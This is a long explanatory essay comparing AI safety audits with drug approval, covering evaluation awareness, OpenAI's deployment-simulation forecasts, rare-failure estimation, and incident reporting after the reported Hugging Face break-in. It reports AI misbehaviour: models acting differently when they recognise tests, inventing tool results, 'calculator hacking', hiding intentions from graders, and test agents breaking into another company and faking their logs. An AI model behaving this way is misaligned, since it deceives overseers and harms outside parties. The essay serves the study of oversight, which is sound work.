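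A high score does not mean that the model behaved better than it would have otherwise. It might take a forbidden action because it has concluded that nothing real is at stake, in which case the audit would exaggerate the danger. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of awareness's effect on behavior for Mythos 5.2. That estimate matters more than the 43%. Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same whether or not it thinks someone is testing it, and if Claude did so perfectly, awareness would not harm the audit.

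According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic found in February 2026 that suppressing Opus 4.6's internal awareness of being tested modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour. The ordinary audit had therefore made the model look somewhat better than it was. The effect in Opus 5.5 could be larger or smaller.

OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, writing that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and that readers should also consider the findings on evaluation awareness.

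Medicine deals with a milder form of this problem through blinding, which keeps patients, and often their doctors, from knowing who gets the drug and who gets a placebo. A patient who knows she is taking a new painkiller may report less pain, and a doctor who knows may look harder for side effects. Patients in a blinded trial still know they are in a trial, and may take their pills more regularly because of it, but this doesn't change the drug's chemistry. Rofecoxib lowered prostacyclin in both trial volunteers and ordinary patients. A language model's behaviour under test can depend on whether the model recognises the test, so auditors would need to hide the test from the model, whereas drug trials don't have to be hidden from their patients.

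One reply is to make the tests more realistic. Scenarios based on real incidents should help, because they contain details nobody would think to invent. But a single implausible email address could still reveal the test, and an impossible task may itself look suspicious. The rise from 32% to 43% between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.2 suggests that realism is not keeping pace with the models' ability to recognise tests, though changes in the scenarios could explain part of the rise.

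The other reply is to examine the model's internal workings. Auditors can then see which transcripts to distrust, and they can suppress the model's awareness of being tested and run the scenario again, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6. This reply is more promising because it measures the effect of awareness directly. But the readings may miss some awareness, and Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that awareness may be more common than the company believes. Suppression may also disturb other parts of the model, so a rise in bad behaviour could be a side effect. To check for that, auditors could disturb something unrelated to the same degree and see whether behaviour also gets worse.

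### A limit that more of the same testing cannot remove

Suppose a new model is safe after release in one possible world and does harm in another, but the auditors have exactly the same evidence in both. Behera and Payal show that there is a limit to how well any decision based on that evidence can do.

The auditors follow some rule, which may include an element of chance. Because the evidence is the same, the rule leads them to release the model with the same probability, p, in both worlds. They also hold it back with the same probability, q, and decline to decide with the same probability, a. Releasing is the mistake in the harmful world, so the error rate there is p. Holding back is the mistake in the safe world, so the error rate there is q. These two add up to 1 − a, and the larger of them must be at least half of that:

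larger error rate ≥ (1 − a)/2

If the auditors decline to decide 20% of the time, they are wrong at least 40% of the time in one of the two worlds. More tests of the same kind don't help, because they would also come out the same in both worlds. The short trials of Picato would likewise have given the same results whether or not the gel caused skin cancer years later.

Behera and Payal present this as a standard statistical result applied to audits of AI agents, not as a new theorem. It requires the evidence to have exactly the same distribution in the two worlds. They built 272 pairs of simulated cases that meet this condition and tested nine decision rules on the evidence. Each rule made identical decisions for the safe and the harmful case. This confirms that the simulations work as intended, but it doesn't measure how often a real audit is in this position.

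An audit of Opus 5.5 would be in this position if a dangerous version of the model behaved well in every test and its internal activity also looked harmless. If the evidence differs even slightly between the two worlds, the bound weakens, and auditors can learn more by repeating whichever test shows the difference. This is another reason to examine the model's internal activity, which might differ even if its behaviour is the same.

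Evidence from after the release can also distinguish the two worlds. Behera and Payal designed a monitor that counts harm in each group of users and decides only when the data are clear enough. With 20,000 attempted observations per case, it approved none of the 272 harmful cases in a synthetic set, though the researchers stress that this does not mean zero risk. They then varied how far the harm rate was from a 15% threshold, how common the affected group was and how many outcomes went unrecorded. Only four of the 18 combinations met their standard of reliability within 20,000 observations. If the affected group makes up 2% of users, 20,000 observations include only about 400 from that group.

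The monitor also works only if the rate of harm is stable, outcomes are independent, and whether data are missing is unrelated to the harm. Drug surveillance often fails the last condition because doctors are more likely to report striking reactions. The monitor relies on data about harm that has already happened, which is acceptable for a wrongly refused login but not for a catastrophe.

Tests of a model on its own are also limited because behaviour after release depends partly on the software around the model and the people who use it. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two medical services built on the same model. One passes on the model's first answer about a drug interaction, while the other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before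 it recommends anything. A test of the model alone cannot show which service is safer.

They also tried four such setups on three leading models and scored 180 transcripts for how well they helped users check the answers. An instruction to support checking raised one model's score to the maximum and had no effect on another's, so a developer can't assume that a safeguard that worked on one model will work on the next. Drug companies have a similar difficulty with patients who take several medicines, but unlike a tablet, an AI product can change when the business offering it changes its software.

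Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings include the conditions under which they are valid and lapse automatically when a key condition no longer holds. They say this can happen within days or weeks.

### Searching for the worst case

Audits have one large advantage over drug trials: a failed test need not injure anyone if the developer isolates it properly. Doctors who suspect that a drug damaged a patient's liver rarely dare to check by giving it again. An auditor who suspects that a model deleted files because of an error message can rerun the same conversation a hundred times with the message and a hundred times without it. Both sets of runs start from identical states, while even the best matched patients differ in unmeasured ways.

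Auditors can also remove some of a model's protections to see what it can do without them. To find out how well Opus 5.5 could run a covert influence campaign, Anthropic tested a version with reduced safety training. A drug trial could not do the equivalent, because no ethics committee would let a company suppress volunteers' immune systems to see how bad an infection could get.

Auditors can search for a failure instead of waiting for it to turn up by chance. If a failure occurs in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary conversations, they need about 30,000 random tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In an adversarial search, they start with a situation that makes the model hesitate, change one detail at a time, and keep the changes that bring it closer to failing. They might find the same failure in a few hundred attempts. The search works even for failures far too rare for random testing,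 as long as a series of near misses leads to them.

A failure found in this way proves that the model can fail, and the developer can try to fix the cause before release. But it doesn't show how often the model would fail this way in ordinary use, because the auditors deliberately chose a difficult situation. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret than a clean random sample. The rule of three doesn't apply, because the attempts depend on each other and don't represent ordinary conversations.

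Anthropic reports that it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards, in Opus 5.5. How reassuring that is depends on the searchers' skill, the time they had and the tools they used. Auditors could measure the searchers' skill by planting a known weakness in a copy of the model and seeing whether the same team finds it, much as Sheshadri and colleagues did with their 56 models.

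## OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour rates before release

In June 2026 OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, a method for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use. OpenAI has the new model answer real messages that people sent to an older model, rather than test scenarios written for the purpose. After release, OpenAI measures the same behaviours and compares the rates with its forecasts.

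Checking OpenAI's forecasts against misbehaviour rates after release is the nearest AI counterpart to checking a drug trial's results against what later happens to patients. It is better in one respect, because OpenAI can count misbehaviour the same way before and after release. Drug trials and later surveillance count harms differently, so a gap between the two rates may reflect only that difference.

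### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) is the company's short account. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Staff take a random sample of recent conversations with an older model, after software has removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
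2. The new model writes the next reply in place of the old model's. Any earlier replies stay as they were.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. A grading model checks each reply for every listed behaviour. The share of replies that show a behaviour is the forecast of its rate after release.
5. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, and staff compare the rates.

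If the grader finds a behaviour in 20 of 100,000 replayed conversations and later in 30 of 100,000 real ones, the forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. A forecast of 45 in 100,000 would have been off by the same factor in the other direction.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. It left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to share their data. Like volunteers in a drug trial, the people in the study were real users but not a random sample of all users.

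The researchers tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results.

### Predictions registered, then revised

OpenAI registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model came out. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The team did not look at the real rates until the next day, so it could not have fitted the forecasts to them. But the main GPT-5.4 results come from these revised forecasts, which a developer would not have had when deciding whether to release the model. The team made its forecasts for the earlier models in retrospect.

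The revision affected the comparison with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's existing test, which consists of messages that had made earlier models misbehave and covers nine kinds of harmful content. The March forecasts were better than estimates based on Challenging Prompts for seven of the nine, but the overall advantage could easily have been luck (p = 0.13). With the April forecasts, the p-value was 0.006. The team then corrected a mistake that had made the older test look worse than it was, which raised the p-value to 0.047. Because they made this correction after seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues say the result should not count as confirmation.

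### How accurate the forecasts were

The median error across the releases was a factor of 1.5, though OpenAI says the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. When the rate of a type of harmful content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts.

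Only four of those 13 cases involved GPT-5.4. Three of the older test's six misses concerned extremist content, where it had found no failures in any model and so could not show whether the rate was rising or falling. For smaller changes, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and Challenging Prompts in 9, both little better than guessing.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers also compared the simulation with a simpler forecast that was harder to beat, which assumed every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer to the actual rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours but was no better overall. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer for 8. But a developer can't know which behaviours those are until after release, and a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on them.

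The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning contradicts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
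| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

These forecasts can be useful, as in the first row, where OpenAI correctly predicted that a common form of dishonesty would triple. But OpenAI also predicted that three of the other behaviours would become less common, and they became more common. Anyone relying on the forecasts would have been reassured about emotional reliance, which then became two and a half times as common.

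### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. When the researchers later replayed older conversations with that model, their automated audit found it, so the method would have revealed the problem before release. This was the only significant new form of misalignment they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. Because it was also fairly common, finding it is only weak evidence that the audit would find a rarer one.

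For GPT-5.4, the forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own post-release conversations. Because these were real user messages, any difference from the real rate had to come from the test setup, not from a change in what users asked. Most of the largest errors came from the setup, and without the errors it introduced, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was running the model through different software from ChatGPT's, as if a drug trial had used a slightly different tablet from the one on sale. They have since fixed this, but only forecasts for later models can show how much the fix helps.

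The researchers also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies. The later audit of about 700,000 real conversations found none. By the rule of three, a clean sample of that size would put the limit at about 1 in 233,000. The researchers chose a weaker limit because they assumed that the audit would reliably detect a new fault only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten such faults. A fault with a rate of 1 in 35,000 would appear 20 times in the sample on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. For ten faults, the chance of missing at least one is therefore at most 5%. This correction is sensible, but it depends on the audit detecting every fault that appears at least ten times. The team could test this by planting faults in the sample.

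### Whether the model can tell

Replayed conversations should be hard to recognise as tests, because real people wrote the messages. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations came from real use or from a test. It labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of each group of conventional tests. Similarly, the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replayed ones and 26.8% of a set of tests for scheming.

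This is a large improvement over conventional tests. However, this comparison replayed GPT-5.2's own conversations. In a real forecast, an older model wrote the earlier replies, and the new model might detect that they do not sound like its own.

### Agents and outside auditors

Chats are relatively easy to replay, but an agent may edit files or send requests to other computers. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its employees.

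To test the imitation, the researchers showed a judging model one real and one simulated continuation of the same session. At first it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After they gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. GPT-5.4 also misbehaved at similar rates in simulated and real sessions. For GPT-5.5, the simulation predicted more misbehaviour in most categories, but the study does not compare that prediction with the model's later record.

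Outside auditors have no access to OpenAI's recent conversations, so the researchers repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those using OpenAI's own data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. An outsider could use them to find large problems, but not to check whether a rate had risen by half.

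### What the forecasts leave out

OpenAI says the method cannot measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. In late 2025, 800 million people used ChatGPT weekly. If each had sent just one message a week, a behaviour at that rate would have occurred 4,000 times a week. That might be tolerable for most of the listed behaviours, but not for one that could kill people.

The forecasts also assume that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. If the new model has a new tool, no old conversation will contain a request that depends on that tool. The rate of a typical misbehaviour also varied more while a model was in use than between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI changed system prompts during that time. Williams and colleagues think that using only the most recent conversations would help.

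OpenAI also graded its own product, using GPT-5 as the grader. Because the same grader produced both the forecasts and the later rates, a close match doesn't show that either is right. If the grader misses half the invented search results, both rates will be half their true values and the forecast will still look accurate. For some kinds of dishonesty, the grader has to read the model's reasoning, so a model that learned to hide its intentions there could escape detection before and after release. An outside group could check for such errors by independently grading a sample of the same conversations.

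### Forecasting from near misses

For rarer failures, researchers can use the fact that a language model picks its words partly at random, so the same message might get a harmless reply 9,999 times and a harmful one once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the probability of a harmful reply to each message. A tester who reads one reply to each message may see no failures, but the probabilities show which messages were most likely to cause one.

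The more messages a model receives, the more dangerous the worst one will usually be. Let p be the probability that the worst of n messages gets a harmful reply. Jones and colleagues found that −ln(−ln p) tends to rise linearly with ln n. They fit a line to the ten most dangerous test messages and extend it to the number of messages expected after release.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 messages gets a harmful reply 1 time in 10,000, or 10^−4, and the worst of 1,000 gets one 1 time in 1,000, or 10^−3. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with every tenfold increase in messages, it will be 2.25 for the worst of 10,000 and about 1.69 for the worst of 100,000. The worst of 100,000 would then get a harmful reply about 1 time in 49, even though no message in the test got one more than 1 time in 1,000.

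Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, using automatically written requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability of a harmful answer to any of 10,000 to 90,000 requests. In 72% of cases the forecast was within a factor of ten of the measured probability. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

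For most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. They also drew the test messages and the later messages from the same source, so the forecasts account for a larger number of messages but not for different kinds of messages, such as those from attackers who adapt to the model.

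### Making a rare failure common

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) estimate how often a model fails on a given prompt. In their main example, a model has to write code that compares two secret tokens without revealing anything about them through its running time. After further training on secure code, the model fails so rarely that 2,000 attempts usually produce no failure. Measuring the failure rates directly, before and after that training, took a few hundred thousand attempts.

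ALE starts from the difference between the model's word probabilities before and after safety training. The researchers reverse and then exaggerate this difference to get a less safe model that fails often. To choose how far to go, they measure how much the replies of increasingly unsafe versions differ from the original model's, which doesn't require grading the replies. Then they grade about 1,000 attempts at the one setting they chose.

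To get back to the rare rate, they need to know how quickly failures become rarer as the exaggeration is removed. Call the amount of exaggeration α. The failure rate P is the sum of the probabilities of all failing replies, so

slope of ln P = average slope of ln p(reply), taken over the failing replies

The slope for each reply comes from the word probabilities already calculated, so a single batch gives both the failure rate and the slope. If the slope stays the same all the way down,

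ln P(target) = ln P(amplified) − slope × distance in α

In the example, 124 of 1,024 attempts failed at 5.5 steps from the safer model. If failures became five times rarer with each step, the safer model would fail about once in 58,000 attempts. A small error in this slope would change the estimate greatly, to 1 in 17,000 if failures became four times rarer with each step, or 1 in 157,000 if they became six times rarer.

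The researchers compared 41 estimates with direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. Some of the true rates were only a few in 100,000. Among the longer programs, one estimate was too low by a factor of eight and another too high by a factor of five. Another estimate was only 14% too low, but this looks partly lucky because none of the failing programs in the direct count had appeared among the amplified failures.

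*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a related method that uses reweighting. Researchers create unsafe versions of a model by altering its internal activity, collect harmful replies from them, and weight each reply by how likely the original model is to write it compared with the unsafe version. A reply that is 1,000 times more likely in the unsafe version counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they can estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. Without reweighting, 500 samples with no harmful replies would only put the rate below about 1 in 167.

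Reichherzer and colleagues also tried reweighting on their own amplified failures. It worked well when the failure took a single form. But when the amplified model rarely wrote the kind of program that caused the original model's failures, reweighting underestimated the failure rate by a factor of up to 77.

Failures can also be concentrated in a few inputs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that about 82% of one model's errors on a type of maths problem occurred when a particular fraction in the problem was 2/7. By testing such inputs more often and correcting for the uneven sampling, they needed up to 156 times fewer runs to estimate the failure rate. They did not test harmful behaviour, where nobody may know which details to vary.

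None of these estimates comes with a guarantee. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) compute a lower bound on the risk that a model gives a harmful reply to a given prompt. They search for harmful replies and add up the model's probabilities of writing them. The bound is guaranteed if the program that labels replies as harmful is right. A developer can use it to show that a model is too dangerous, but not that it is safe, because the search may have missed other harmful replies.

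### What would make these precursors trustworthy

Hy's law rests on a record of how many patients with drug-induced jaundice died. ALE and the method of Jones and colleagues partly avoid needing such a record, because they calculate how common failures relate to rare ones from the model's own probabilities instead of from past disasters.

However, ALE is more like raising the dose of a drug than watching for a milder injury. It amplifies a failure that someone has already defined, and only if safety training changed how often that failure occurs. Reichherzer and colleagues tested it only on a small model, Qwen3-8B, with short pieces of code. Neither method provides the kind of ratio that makes jaundice useful to a drug regulator, such as how many invented search results to expect for each act of sabotage, or shows whether the two are related at all.

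These methods for rare failures have also been tested only against further laboratory measurements, whereas OpenAI checked its estimates for common failures against what happened after a model's release. A developer could register a forecast for a harmless behaviour expected in 1 of every million replies, then grade 10 million real conversations after release, about 14 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-5.4. If the forecast were right, the developer would find about ten cases, enough to estimate the true rate to within a factor of about two. Several such forecasts, for different models and behaviours, would show how far to trust the method for failures too harmful to wait for.

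## Approval proposals and incident reporting for AI models

AI developers decide for themselves whether their test results justify releasing a model. For drugs, the FDA makes that decision and can refuse approval. In 2026 American officials and researchers argued over whether AI needs a regulator with the same power. They also argued over what developers should have to report when something goes wrong, because in July AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

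### "Just like an FDA drug"

On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an executive order on new AI models. Companies would release the models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", he said (Bloomberg Law, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The aim was to protect business and government networks from cyberattacks that used such models.

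President Trump's 2 June order was much weaker. It directed agencies to design a framework under which developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Under the order, this framework does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A developer can therefore skip the review, or get a bad result from it, and still release the model.

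In October, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist and AI pioneer, said AI should at least have a process like drug approval, in which companies have to do "about $1 billion worth of work" to convince the FDA, according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*. In November, he told the Guardian that companies should give an independent authority "very good statistical evidence" that a model does more good than harm. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* quotes him as saying that thalidomide showed it was wrong to let companies release a product first and sue them later.

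Thalidomide is a good argument for having a regulator, since the FDA had not approved the drug when its effects became known, and far fewer American children were harmed. But a regulator also has to ask for the right evidence. One that required evidence only that thalidomide was a safe sedative for adults who were not pregnant might well have approved it.

Good statistical evidence is also harder to get for AI than Hinton's remark suggests. Suppose government reviewers run 10,000 independent test scenarios a day for 30 days and see no serious failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. If people have 100 million conversations a day with the model, it could still fail seriously 1,000 times a day. A month of testing also can't reveal a harm that takes a year of use to develop.

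### What approval needs in order to work

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. They describe six conditions that help such a system work for drugs and ask whether AI meets them.

| Condition | Drugs | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable product | A molecule, which stays the same | A model that its developer and others can keep changing |
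| Identifiable companies | A sponsor that files the application | A few well-known developers, but many firms that adapt and deploy their models |
| Tests that measure the risk | Long experience with harms such as liver injury | Many harms without known probabilities, and some that nobody has imagined |
| Testing the regulator can see | Trials registered with the FDA | Tests that developers choose and often keep private |
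| Development the regulator can see | Insurers and drug enforcement agencies make secret sales difficult | Large training runs need big data centres, but smaller changes are easy to hide |
| A supportive industry and professions | A manageable number of firms, and doctors who control prescribing | Few large developers so far, and no equivalent of the doctor |

AI comes closest to meeting the conditions on companies and development. Training a leading model is so expensive that few companies can do it, and the firms that rent out computing power could notice a large training run even if the developer did not report it. Cheaper training methods could change this.

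Defining the product is a bigger difficulty. Adjusting a model's weights or connecting it to new software can change how dangerous it is, so a regulator has to decide which changes require a new application. Requiring approval for every change would halt ordinary maintenance, but a rule that covered only new model names would have missed the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic.

Measuring the risk is harder still. A toxicologist checking for liver injury knows what it looks like, how to measure it and what tends to follow. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish two kinds of AI harm, those that people can list but cannot assign a probability to and those that nobody has thought of. They compare red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model fail, to banks' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks' results were probably accurate for the scenarios tested, but those scenarios did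 not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Regulators struggle to get test results even from drug companies. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. Regulators watch banks more closely, with more than 60,000 government examiners in the United States as of 2022, but there is no comparable oversight of AI developers.

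None of this makes approval impossible, as Carpenter and Ezell say. New laws could create some of the missing conditions, as they did for drugs. An American drug company must register a drug with the FDA before testing it on people, which is partly why trials are visible. A law could similarly require AI developers to register training runs and planned tests, but it could not give regulators decades of experience with the harms.

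Approval at release would come too late to prevent some harms from AI models. A failed drug can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone, but a thief can copy an unreleased model's weights, and a model with access to tools can do damage during a test. Drug companies need the FDA's permission before they give an experimental drug to people. An AI regulator worried about accidents in testing would need a similar requirement for tests that could affect outsiders.

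### The benefits of a veto and what it costs

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued for FDA-style oversight in a 2023 report by Stein and Dunlop. It wanted developers to prove that their models are safe, and regulators to examine the evidence themselves, before release and for as long as the product is in use. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, made a similar argument in 2024, drawing on the FDA's history. It stressed that companies produce reliable information about a product because regulators have the power to keep it off the market.

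Carpenter and Ezell explain why that power changes what companies do. A regulator usually wants more evidence than the company would need to convince itself, so the company runs more tests. The company also has a reason not to hide bad results, since a reputation for doing so would make it harder to get future products approved. Rofecoxib shows the limits of this incentive, but even in that case the FDA had the full count of heart attacks in the VIGOR trial, which readers of the published paper did not.

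The main objection to requiring approval is that it keeps useful products from people who need them. Most of the burden comes from the tests rather than from waiting for the regulator's decision, according to Carpenter and Ezell. For AI, a fixed 30-day review may be tolerable, because developers can work on the next model during it and the public would get each model only a month later. But if a review took as long as a large drug trial, the developer would have replaced the model several times before it ended, and a competitor in a country without such a rule would have released something better.

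Some critics would rely on lawsuits and self-regulation instead of approval. Carpenter and Ezell reply that drugs are subject to both approval and lawsuits, so a government need not choose. California's case against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in shows the weakness of lawsuits alone, since the state filed it in November, four months after the event.

Approval also gives officials a favour to grant, and companies will lobby for it, as they have for American licences to export AI chips. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had cultivated a close relationship with the president. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts a later New York Times investigation, which found that the approved buyers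 and assemblers included companies tied to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military. A licence for AI models that depended on an official's judgement would be open to the same pressure, in favour of friends or against critics. Publishing the tests and pass marks in advance, as the FDA did with its margins for diabetes drugs, would leave less room for this.

An agency would also need money and staff. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, notes that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year, while Amazon alone invested $4 billion in Anthropic. An agency that small would have to rely largely on the developers' own tests.

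### Who disclosed the Hugging Face break-in

According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026, the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, and it then made its role public. OpenAI had been testing the agents' cybersecurity skills, and the public had no access to them.

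On 26 August OpenAI published its report, along with accounts by two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research. The two groups found that about 1,200 agents had discovered an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. But OpenAI had limited their work. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had responded.

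The public therefore knows a good deal about what the agents did and much less about what OpenAI's managers knew beforehand. A drug company would leave a similar gap if it let outsiders study how its pill damages the liver, but not when its staff first saw abnormal blood tests.

Other incidents became public in other ways. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had entered outside systems without permission, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November and called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". He described it as one of 80 known incidents. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that every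 major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge and that the suit appeared to single the company out. The suit is based on public nuisance and unfair business practices laws, not on a failure to file an incident report.

### Why California did not require a report

California already had a law on reporting AI incidents. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, developers of the largest models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Four kinds of event qualify:

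1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without authorisation, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
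4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state Assembly hearing that the Hugging Face incident "did not meet the threshold". This is easy to understand for the first three kinds of event because, although OpenAI had lost control of its agents, nobody is known to have been injured and the damage was far below $1 billion.

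The fourth is less clear. Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which could count as deceiving the developer. They did so in a test designed to measure hacking skill, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, so the exception may not apply. The state would still have had to decide whether the deception showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Snow also spoke 16 days before the outside investigators published their findings. The office has since said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

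Drug companies have much less room to decide that an event falls below the threshold. During a trial, an American company must tell the FDA about any serious and unexpected reaction that it has reason to think the drug caused. This rule applies even if the reaction occurs in only one patient and the drug is not yet on sale.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
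| FDA, drug in trials | One serious, unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused | 15 days, or 7 if fatal or life-threatening | The FDA can halt the trial |
| FDA, approved drug | One serious, unexpected adverse event reported to the company | 15 days | The FDA can order a study or a label change |
| California, SB 53 | The four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state reviews the report, with no independent investigation required |
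| EU AI Act | A serious incident with one of the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay | No independent investigation required |

The reporting deadline in SB 53 runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, although the California Assembly's analysis of the bill described it as 15 days from the incident. The difference matters when a developer is slow to notice. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to work out that its agents were probably behind it. Under the enacted text, a company with poor monitoring has more time after an incident to report it than one that monitors its models closely.

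New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It largely follows California's approach, and its shorter deadline applies only to incidents that developers must report.

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the break-in, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. Libnanews' *AI* describes the duty in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice suggests deadlines for different harms. But GovAI points out that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation or oblige developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

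The public might not have learned much from a report to California either. The state keeps incident reports out of public records. From 2027 it must publish a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal database. The law covers so few developers that a usefully detailed account would often reveal the company involved, so the summaries may be vague. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that it is unclear what consequences a report will have. By contrast, the FDA now publishes individual drug reports as they arrive and can order the company to investigate.

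In August, OpenAI itself asked California to widen the law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That wording fits the Hugging Face case, perhaps too closely, because the next incident may not involve confidential information. OpenAI's leaders had opposed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. The governor vetoed it in 2024. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the break-in.

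### How much developers should have to report

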